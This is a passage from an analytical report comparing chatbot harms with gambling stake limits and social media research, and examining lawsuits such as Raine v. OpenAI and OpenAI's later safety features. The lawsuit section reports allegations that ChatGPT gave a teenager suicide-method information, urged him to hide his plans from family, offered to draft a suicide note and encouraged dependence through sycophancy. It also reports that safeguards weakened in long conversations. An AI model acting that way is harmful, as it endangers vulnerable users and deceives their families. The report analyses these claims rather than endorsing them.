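where the margin is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. Until April 2019, customers of British betting shops could stake £100 on roulette every 20 seconds at machines called fixed-odds betting terminals. The government then cut the maximum to £2. Online slots had no legal maximum until 2025, when Britain set one of £5 a spin in April and a lower one of £2 for people aged 18 to 24 in May. The table shows the average loss from an hour of uninterrupted play at the maximum stake, with assumed margins for the slots.

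| Game | Maximum stake | Seconds per play | Margin | Average loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Terminal roulette since then | £2 | 20 | 2.7% | £10 |
| Slot game on the same terminal | £2 | 2.5 | 10% | £288 |
| Online slot, age 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 | 5% | £360 |
| Online slot, age 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 | 5% | £144 |

The limit made terminal roulette almost harmless by this measure, but a customer who switched to a slot game on the same machine could still lose £288 an hour, and many did switch. Slowing a slot from 2.5 to 5 seconds a spin would halve the loss, just as halving the stake would. If a regulator limits only one of the three factors, operators and customers can offset the limit by changing the other two.

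The effect of the 2019 cut on people's health was hard to measure because the pandemic closed the betting shops less than a year later. The online limits are also hard to judge from revenue. Operators earned more from online slots in the first months under the limits than a year earlier, but most spins had always been for less than £5, and the limits were meant for larger stakes.

Norway offers a somewhat better test. In 2006 it banned slot machines from accepting banknotes, which made fast, heavy play more awkward for everyone. Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, report that teenagers then gambled less often and fewer had gambling problems. This is what Rose's theory predicts, but there was no comparison country, so some of the fall could have had other causes. Their systematic review found only four studies of whether total gambling and problem gambling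 rise and fall together, and all four suggested that they do.

### Whose money is it?

Jutla compared chatbot companies' talk of AI literacy to the gambling industry's talk of responsibility. The comparison fits their rhetoric, but the two businesses make money differently.

Gambling companies depend heavily on the people they harm. In a Finnish study reviewed by Kesaite and colleagues, problem gamblers were 2.8% of the sample but accounted for 18.8% of the spending. In a study of online casino customers' accounts, people with gambling problems accounted for more than 70% of the spending. An operator that protected all these customers would lose much of its income.

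OpenAI has not published equivalent figures for ChatGPT, but its share is probably much smaller. The three groups in OpenAI's weekly count make up at most 0.37% of users. Even if they used ChatGPT ten times as much as the average person, they would account for only 3.7% of its use. Companion apps could be very different, because they sell attachment. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing and subscribers pay a flat fee, so a sleepless night of conversation uses computing power without bringing in extra money, unlike a sleepless night at an online casino. Advertising weakens this difference, because advertisers pay for attention.

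A chatbot company could therefore afford to lose its most endangered users. Protecting the people harmed by gambling cuts into the industry's profits, whereas protecting the people harmed by chatbots may mainly require changes that other users dislike, as the protests over GPT-4o suggested.

### A stake limit for conversations

The counterpart of a stake limit would be a restriction on the product that applies to every user and caps how much harm one session can do. For delusions, the formula for gambling losses suggests an analogous one:

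hours × replies per hour × the share of replies that affirm the delusion.

If a person who is becoming delusional talks to a chatbot for ten hours, at 30 replies an hour, and the chatbot affirms delusions at the 41% rate that Aquilina and colleagues found for Llama-3.3-70B, the person would read 123 affirmations. Capping the session at three hours would reduce this to 37. Using a model that affirms delusions in 5% of replies would reduce it to 15 without a cap, but the person would still lose a night's sleep. OpenAI's pop-up reminders to take a break address session length, but they encourage users to stop, as the gambling slogan "When the fun stops, stop" does, rather than enforcing a limit.

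Self-exclusion would probably work worse for chatbots than for gambling. A gambler can see the losses on a bank statement and may decide to be locked out, but a person who believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy has no reason to ask for that. Self-exclusion could still suit people who know they have had a psychotic episode, or who feel too attached to a companion chatbot and want to stop using it.

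The dispute over reduced savings applies equally to emotional reliance. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot doesn't spend it with friends, which may be a harm or just a preference. Delfabbro and King's objection also applies to the questionnaire that classed 76% of users as dependent. It would help here too to ask, as they proposed, how serious the problem is and whether the product caused it.

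The analogy with gambling fails when benefits are counted. Browne and Rockloff agreed with their critics that a full account of gambling must include the pleasure people get from it, and a later study in Tasmania that tried to do so found that gamblers and those close to them were probably still worse off overall. Chatbots help people work, study and understand their illnesses, and some people in distress say they find comfort in them. A limit on use would take some of these benefits away from everyone. If it prevented one crisis per 100,000 users a year and took one useful hour from each user, users would lose 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, for each crisis prevented. Gambling regulators seldom face a loss like that when they slow down a slot machine. A chatbot company can avoid most of it by changing how the model answers delusional users instead of limiting use.

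## Social media: small averages and unequal effects

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms adolescents' mental health at all, partly because their studies make different comparisons. Large surveys compare heavy users with light users, diary studies compare the same person's good and bad days, and one well-known study compared whole colleges before and after Facebook arrived.

### A 0.4% association

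In 2019 the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used three large surveys to examine how young people's use of digital technology correlated with their well-being. The surveys had 355,358 participants, according to the abstract on an Athabasca University site. Researchers analysing such surveys must choose which questions measure well-being and what to adjust for, and these choices can easily lead them to the answer they expected. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the analysis in many defensible ways and reported the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis. The association was negative but tiny, and technology use explained at most 0.4% of adolescent well-being, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

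The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Suppose half of a country's 10 million adolescents are heavy users, and "low well-being" means the worst-off tenth. With that correlation, 11.1% of heavy users and 8.9% of light users would have low well-being. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for about 110,000 adolescents with low well-being. A health minister could reasonably care about a correlation this small, even though it is useless for predicting how one teenager feels.

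Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online, so the true effect could be zero. It could also be larger than the correlation suggests, because a survey cannot detect harm that affects heavy and light users equally. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the study measured only how long people used technology, so a 12-year-old doing schoolwork on a computer counted the same as one scrolling through posts at 10pm.

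Researchers also describe the same results differently. *Social media use and its impact on adolescent mental health* (Valkenburg, Meier and Beyens, 2022) examined existing reviews and found that most described the associations as weak or inconsistent, while a few described them as substantial and harmful.

### From most unaffected to most harmed

As in the chatbot trials, an average near zero could hide harm to some people and benefit to others. Patti Valkenburg's group at the University of Amsterdam looked for these differences by questioning the same adolescents repeatedly. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020), participants reported how they felt six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as reading other people's posts, 44% felt neither better nor worse, 46% felt better and 10% felt worse. *Social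 Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* followed 387 adolescents for three weeks and found no change in well-being in 45%, only declines in 28% and only improvements in 26%.

These results are compatible with a tiny correlation in the surveys. If 28% of adolescents lost 0.15 standard deviations of well-being, 26% gained as much, and the rest were unaffected, the average loss would be 0.003 standard deviations, too small for any survey to detect.

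The group's longest study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), then produced very different results. The researchers asked 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 to fill in a short diary every evening for 100 days in 2023. Participants rated how happy they had been, how satisfied they were with themselves and how close they felt to their friends, and reported their time on the platforms they used most. On days of heavier use, 64% tended to be less happy, 24% showed little or no difference, and 11% tended to be happier. The researchers concluded that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents.

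Their numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. The average effect on happiness was −0.08 standard deviations. Given the spread they report, this means the typical participant was 1.2 points less happy, on a scale of 0 to 100, on a day with about 97 more minutes of social media than usual. The researchers classed an adolescent as harmed if the effect was below −0.05 and helped if it was above 0.05. With a cut-off so close to the average, a small shift in the average moves many people into another category. The table compares the two studies with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.09, chosen to fit the three-week results.

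| | Worse | Little or no change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-week study | 28% | 45% | 26% |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 100-day study | 64% | 24% | 11% |
| The same curve centred on −0.08 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

"Most are unaffected" and "most are harmed" can therefore describe nearly the same curve, moved by 0.08, which is the kind of shift Rose had in mind. The 100-day study also contains the survey result. When the researchers compared adolescents with one another, the correlation between average use and average happiness was also −0.08, which accounts for 0.6% of the variation and was not statistically significant.

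The shift could be real, because the earlier studies predate the spread of feeds like TikTok's, in which an algorithm picks an endless series of videos. Time on TikTok and YouTube was associated with lower scores on all three questions, and time on Instagram showed the same pattern more weakly. Time on Snapchat and WhatsApp, which people use mainly to message friends, was associated with feeling closer to friends. But participants reported their mood and their use for the same day, so a teenager stuck at home with flu might have been unhappy first and watched videos afterwards. Similarly, people probably send more WhatsApp messages on days when they are seeing their friends.

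Researchers have also found it hard to identify the susceptible adolescents. In the 100-day study, those with mostly negative effects did not differ significantly from the others in age or in how clear a sense they had of themselves, and the evidence on gender was inconclusive. *Changing or stable?* compared two three-week studies of the same adolescents, conducted six months apart with a pandemic lockdown in between, and found that the effects had changed for about half to two-thirds of them. Some of that change must be measurement error. But if susceptibility does change over time, a company that identified vulnerable teenagers in spring would be protecting some of the wrong ones by autumn.

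Hours of use would not identify them either. *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that the 16.9% of these 479 adolescents who were clinically depressed posted as often and scrolled for as long as the others, but reported feeling twice as insecure.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. Students did not choose when their college got access, so the study is closer to an experiment than a comparison of people who chose how much to use Facebook would be.

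The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that depression rises from 25% to 28% of students at a college that gets Facebook, while at a college still waiting for it the rate goes from 24% to 25%. The estimated effect is

(28 − 25) − (25 − 24) = 2 percentage points.

The subtraction removes permanent differences between the colleges and any changes common to both. It works only if the two colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. Braghieri and colleagues checked the semesters before Facebook arrived and found no sign of diverging trends.

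Facebook's arrival worsened the study's index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, or by between 0.077 and 0.137 depending on what the researchers adjusted for. They calculated that this was equivalent to a rise in depression from 25% to 27%. Shifting an entire bell curve by 0.085 standard deviations would raise a 25% rate to 27.8%, so the result is roughly what a small shift in everyone would produce.

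But Facebook did not affect all students equally. Braghieri and colleagues used fixed characteristics such as age, gender and race to predict each student's susceptibility to mental illness. Symptoms tended to worsen more among the more susceptible, and the increase in diagnoses and treatment for depression was four times as large in the most susceptible fifth of students as in the least susceptible fifth. This is good evidence that one product can pose a population-level risk and also depend on individual vulnerability for its effects, since Facebook raised the overall rate and raised it most among the vulnerable.

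The effect also grew with time. Five semesters of access raised a student's chance of a depression diagnosis by about 32%. The researchers estimated that Facebook could account for 24% of the rise in severe depression among students from 2000 to 2019. That figure is much less secure because they assumed that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with exposure, while their own results suggest that it does build up.

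### Harm to people outside the network

The estimate of 0.085 covers all the students surveyed, including the roughly 15% who never joined Facebook. A student without an account could still miss parties that others arranged there, or find that friends had less time for them. In the following invented example, a network makes everyone on a campus worse off, and non-users most of all.

| Situation | Well-being, in standard deviations |
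|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has the network | 0 |
| A student uses it, as most others do | −0.08 |
| A student does not use it, though most others do | −0.10 |

A survey of this campus would find users slightly happier than non-users. A trial that paid one student to quit would find that quitting did harm, because the student would drop from −0.08 to −0.10 while everyone else stayed on the network. Both studies would make the network look mildly beneficial. The loss would show up only in a comparison with a campus that didn't have the network.

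The evidence that Facebook harmed non-users is weak. Braghieri and colleagues could not separate users from non-users, but they doubt that non-users account for the result, because an effect confined to them would have to be implausibly large, at 0.57 standard deviations. The effect on severe depression (0.07) was also close to the 0.09 found in an earlier experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook, which suggests that most of the harm came from using it.

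Chatbots could affect non-users too. Some people who gave up AI assistants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues turned to friends instead. Presumably those friends, including any who didn't use chatbots, had been hearing from them less. The families of people who become delusional also suffer. But people without a ChatGPT account aren't left out of social events, and a chatbot doesn't show its users an edited version of their classmates' lives, which Braghieri and colleagues think is the main way Facebook did harm. It would therefore be wrong to expect chatbots' effects to have the same size or cause as Facebook's. A fair test would need to compare whole communities, such as universities that bought access for their students in different years.

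### A substantial factor

Social media companies have long answered their critics with parental controls and extra protections for teenagers. In court, their best defence concerns causes. It is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her, as the law professor Gregory Dickinson points out in Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

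The first individual lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a US verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or KGM, who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. Meta's lawyers stressed other hardships in her childhood. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. The jury set damages at $6 million, half of them punitive, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

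Under California law, a substantial factor in causing harm need not be the only cause, so Kaley's earlier difficulties did not defeat her claim. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Those features reach every user, but the verdict concerns one person and does not show how many others they harmed.

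Four American states made the broader claim in August 2026, when they took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of deliberately addicting children and contributing to a youth mental health crisis. Meta disputed this and said the evidence would show its commitment to young people (Ortutay, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*, 2026). The states argued that its platforms preyed on the vulnerability of young brains, according to the headline of the Associated Press's *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). If every adolescent is vulnerable, a company cannot treat vulnerability as a problem that affects only a few customers.

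Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Individual cases have also been ending in settlements. More than 3,000 are pending together in California and more than 3,000 in a federal court, and judges choose a few to try first as a guide to the rest. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that this was meant to work like statistical sampling, which fails if the parties settle the sample. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled the latest test case on 2 November, days after Meta did. Dickinson thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, so the settlements are poor evidence about causation.

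### Limits for every teenager

Meta's settlement follows a population strategy, at least among minors, because it doesn't require anyone to work out which teenagers are susceptible. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6am. Meta must also stop push notifications during school hours and offer a feed that is not personalised.

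But the rules apply only to Meta's platforms. The Dutch adolescents spent an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes a day on their favourite platforms combined, and TikTok and YouTube had worse results than Instagram. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, much as British roulette players moved to slot games. Meta has an obvious interest in preventing that. It will pay at least $12 billion, and another $5 billion if the states persuade its competitors to accept similar rules. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for this arrangement. TikTok has since accepted similar-looking terms in a settlement with Alabama.

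A settlement can also go further than a law might. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers doubt these concessions would have survived a constitutional challenge if a legislature or court had imposed them.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. This early figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts under a false age, or whether anyone's mental health improved.

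Measuring the law's effect on health will be harder than measuring Facebook's, because the law took effect across the whole country on one day, while Facebook reached colleges at different times. Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over, but the older group may also use social media differently once their younger friends have gone. They could instead compare Australia with New Zealand. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points from a depression rate of 25% would take about 7,000 adolescents in each country. A sample of that size is feasible, but other differences between the countries could easily have as large an effect on depression rates.

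An age limit has an advantage that trials of individuals can't measure. In the campus example, a student who quits alone loses 0.02 standard deviations, but all students gain if everyone quits. The drawback is that the law treats different products alike. It covers Snapchat, although for 71.5% of Snapchat users in the Dutch study, time on the app was associated with feeling closer to friends.

### Lessons for chatbots

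The diary studies give reason for caution about any claim that chatbots harm a certain percentage of their users, because the percentage can double when the average moves slightly or researchers choose another cut-off. In the Facebook study, the effects built up over semesters, and *From days to months*, which uses the same 100-day diaries, reports that the effect of social media on adolescents' stress also accumulates. The month-long chatbot trials that found no average harm to health could have missed an effect that builds up this slowly.

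The Facebook method would work for common outcomes such as loneliness, depression and emotional reliance, provided chatbots or new features reached comparable groups at different times. Studying psychosis this way would require far more data. Among the roughly 360,000 survey responses that Braghieri and colleagues analysed, one would expect about 90 first episodes of psychosis in a year. If chatbots raised that rate by 9%, roughly the proportional increase the researchers found for depression, there would be eight more cases, but chance alone could change the total by about 19.

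Of the measures used for social media, age limits apply least well to chatbots. They might reduce emotional reliance among teenagers, but most of the people known to have become delusional while using chatbots were old enough to pass any age check. Ms. A was 26, and the median age of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened was 27.5.

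## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

In a lawsuit over a death, the court has to decide what happened to one person, whether or not good statistics exist. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the leading chatbot case, two parents blame ChatGPT's design for their son's suicide, and OpenAI points to his mental health before he used it. Nine American states have since brought a different claim, about what OpenAI told all its customers.

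### The Raines' allegations

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, dated October 2025, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, supplied information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

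The Raines blame decisions that applied to every user. They say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to give users who brought up self-harm space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care". The parents argue that these instructions conflicted, and that OpenAI failed to stop conversations about self-harm automatically, although it did block requests for copyrighted text. They also say that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike warmth and sycophancy were defects because they encouraged dependence.

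According to the Raines, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February change. The timing is weak evidence of the change's effect, since someone whose condition is worsening may also use a chatbot more often. He started using ChatGPT after the May 2024 change, so his use before and after it cannot be compared. The flattering update of late April 2025 cannot explain his death because OpenAI released it 13 days afterwards, although an earlier sycophantic version had come out in late March.

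### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. This weakness now features in the case.

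The Raines also cite test results from a safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when OpenAI tested it with single messages but 73.5% when tested with whole dialogues. The Raines infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before releasing it. They still call the focus on long conversations a distraction. They say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and that OpenAI's real fault was dropping the refusal rule.

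These explanations imply different fixes. A company can strengthen safeguards that weaken over long conversations, or limit conversation length, but if the instructions were wrong from the start, short conversations were dangerous too. In DelusionEval, longer histories made models respond worse to suicidal thoughts, which supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't rule out the parents'.

### OpenAI's answer

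In November 2025 OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it. The company also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he said he had asked people around him for help and been ignored.

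OpenAI also blamed, in whole or in part, Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

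The two sides' numbers are compatible. The Raines say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times. If that count and OpenAI's count of referrals are both right, ChatGPT referred him to help about once for every dozen mentions, and a jury would need to know what it said in the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) accuses the Raines of quoting the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some sealed.

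### Twelve cases before one judge

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (3 February 2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, perhaps because they had sued ten weeks before the next families and did not want to wait for them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council of California then based the joint proceeding in San Francisco.

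More families have sued since. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father believes ChatGPT convinced the boy that someone with his character was bound to suffer. When KQED published the report on 1 December, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for such deaths.

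Coordination lets one judge handle the documents, witnesses and legal arguments that the cases share, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss. In the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs wrote that consumers were "at risk at an industrial scale" and cited a court's earlier coordination of 600 breast implant cases. The implant litigation is also a reason for caution about causation, because manufacturers paid billions of dollars over claims that silicone implants caused autoimmune disease, and large studies mostly failed to find such a link.

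### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's earlier lawsuit tested whether a case like the Raines' could proceed. She sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked at length with the app's invented characters. PolitiFact reported that the company denied her allegations. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The judge also let Garcia treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

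A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence. The ruling is encouraging for the Raines, but a federal decision about Florida law does not bind a California court.

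### When earlier illness is a defence

Adam's mental health before he used ChatGPT matters under some legal rules and hardly at all under others.

| Rule | What the court asks | Does earlier illness help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual cause | Would the death have happened anyway? | Yes, if the illness would probably have led to it |
| Foreseeability | Could the company have expected this kind of harm? | Seldom, because some users of any mass product are ill |
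| Intervening act | Was the suicide an independent act that broke the chain of causes? | Sometimes, but severe illness also makes an act less independent |
| Taking the victim as found | Does the company owe less because the person was unusually fragile? | No, except for harm that the illness would have caused anyway |
| Defective design | Is the product less safe than consumers expect, or are its risks greater than its benefits? | No, because the test concerns the product |

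Factual cause depends on the same "substantial factor" test that a Los Angeles jury applied to Meta and YouTube. Under it, a history of suicidal thoughts is a defence only if the death would have happened anyway, which in a design case means even if ChatGPT had lacked the defect. A jury could accept that Adam would have been suicidal without any chatbot and still find that he would have survived with a safer one.

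In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what a user planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument about foreseeability is harder to make against the Raines if OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. OpenAI's terms of use also weaken it, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it. The terms may still help OpenAI, since Californian juries can reduce damages for a user's own share of the fault. OpenAI's weekly count of users in crisis makes harm to vulnerable people easy to foresee, but the company published it six months after Adam died.

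Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which a careless defendant was not liable. California softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), under which a careless defendant can be liable for causing a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse to kill themselves. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide, and OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those counsellors. The Raines therefore stress what ChatGPT allegedly did. They object that Altman talks about saving suicidal users when, in their view, his product actively contributed to their son's death.

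The legal rule least favourable to the individual vulnerability account is that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them. Someone who carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones must pay for all his fractures, even if a healthy man would only have had a bruise. But the rule applies only after a family has proved that the chatbot company was at fault and that its fault caused harm.

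Plaintiffs report different mental health histories. Seven lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, even in people with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Causation is easier to prove when the user had no earlier problems, but a diagnosis could make the harm easier to foresee if the user had told the chatbot about it.

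### Judging the design

California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines say GPT-4o fails both. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, or if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once a family shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). Those benefits and dangers concern everyone who uses the product, so a lawsuit over one death can depend on how much good and harm the design does across the population.

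The main safer alternative the Raines propose is the old refusal rule, along with an automatic end to dangerous conversations. It is uncertain whether this would be safer overall. A refusal would have kept ChatGPT from giving information about suicide methods, but refusals could also leave other people alone in a crisis, and nobody has published a count of either outcome. A narrower alternative would be a chatbot that keeps talking but never gives such information or encourages a suicide plan. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that this is unreasonable, because it says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions.

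### Why a higher rate does not prove one case

A family in a civil case has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose 100 people in a large group would die by suicide without a chatbot and 130 would with one. The chatbot has raised the risk by 30%, and 30 of the 130 deaths, or 23%, are excess. If a court knew only that someone in the group had used the chatbot and died by suicide, the best estimate of the chance that the chatbot caused the death would be 23%, and the family would lose.

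In general, if users have R times the risk they would have had otherwise, the excess share of their deaths is

(R − 1) / R.

This exceeds 50% only if the risk more than doubles. The table applies the formula, using hypothetical increases in risk, to the 71,000 suicides a year expected among 800 million people at the global suicide rate.

| Increase in risk | Additional deaths a year | Chance that the product caused a given user's death |
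|---|---|---|
| 13% | 9,300 | 12% |
| 30% | 21,000 | 23% |
| 100% | 71,000 | 50% |
| 200% | 142,000 | 67% |

A product could therefore cause 21,000 deaths a year, yet no family could win on the statistics alone. If the increase were 110%, every family could win, even though nearly half of their relatives would have died anyway.

The 23% may be too low because the 30 additional deaths are a net figure. If the chatbot prevented 20 of the original 100 deaths and caused 50 others, the total would still be 130, but the chatbot would have caused 38% of them.

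Earlier illness may also change the probability that a chatbot caused a death. Suppose the chatbot adds 3 deaths per 100,000 people a year, whatever their health. If someone's risk was otherwise 10 per 100,000, the chance that the chatbot caused the death is 3 in 13, or 23%. If illness had already raised the person's risk to 200 per 100,000, the chance is 3 in 203, or 1.5%. But if the chatbot multiplies everyone's risk by 1.3, the chance is 23% in both cases. The history OpenAI describes therefore weakens the statistical case only if the chatbot raises ill people's risk by a smaller percentage than other people's. No chatbot trial has settled whether it does. When Facebook reached American colleges, diagnoses and treatment for depression increased most among the most susceptible students.

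Evidence about the individual can raise the probability above 50%. Suppose the chatbot encouraged a suicide plan in 24 of the 30 excess deaths and in 10 of the other 100. Then 24 of the 34 deaths with such encouragement in the chat logs are excess, so the probability that any one of them is excess is 71%. Nobody can sort real deaths this neatly, so a jury would have to judge from transcripts and expert testimony how much the encouragement mattered. It therefore matters a great deal whether the Raines quoted Adam's chats fairly.

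### Claims by the states

State attorneys general can avoid most of these problems of proof. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight October suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

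The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were not. They cite incidents in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They describe sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

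The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which it enforces in the public interest. Under laws of this kind, a state generally has to show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that it caused anyone's death, so one user's earlier illness is almost irrelevant. The number of users could greatly affect the penalty, because Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

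The states therefore treat OpenAI's conduct as a pattern across consumers, whereas each family has to prove what caused one death. But the states have not measured a rate of harm, and they do not need to for the deception claims. OpenAI could lose on those claims even if ChatGPT had prevented more suicides than it caused, provided the company had overstated how safe the product was. It might also satisfy a court on those claims by giving customers blunter warnings without changing the model. To change how ChatGPT answers people in crisis, the states would have to win their claims about its design or negotiate a settlement that covers the design, as they did with Meta.

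## Detecting users at risk in ChatGPT

The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. Since his death, the company has added several features meant to identify and protect users at risk. This is a high-risk strategy, meaning that it targets the most vulnerable people rather than all users. It can fail if OpenAI misjudges who is at risk or responds badly to the people it identifies correctly.

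### Features for particular users

By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, so a different model could answer without the user asking to switch.

OpenAI introduced parental controls the month before. Parents who link accounts with a child aged 13 to 17 can set quiet hours and switch off voice mode, memory and image generation, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. They can also receive alerts about signs of acute distress.

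Teenagers can lie about their age, so OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and what age the owner gave. Adults mistaken for teenagers can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the picture within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

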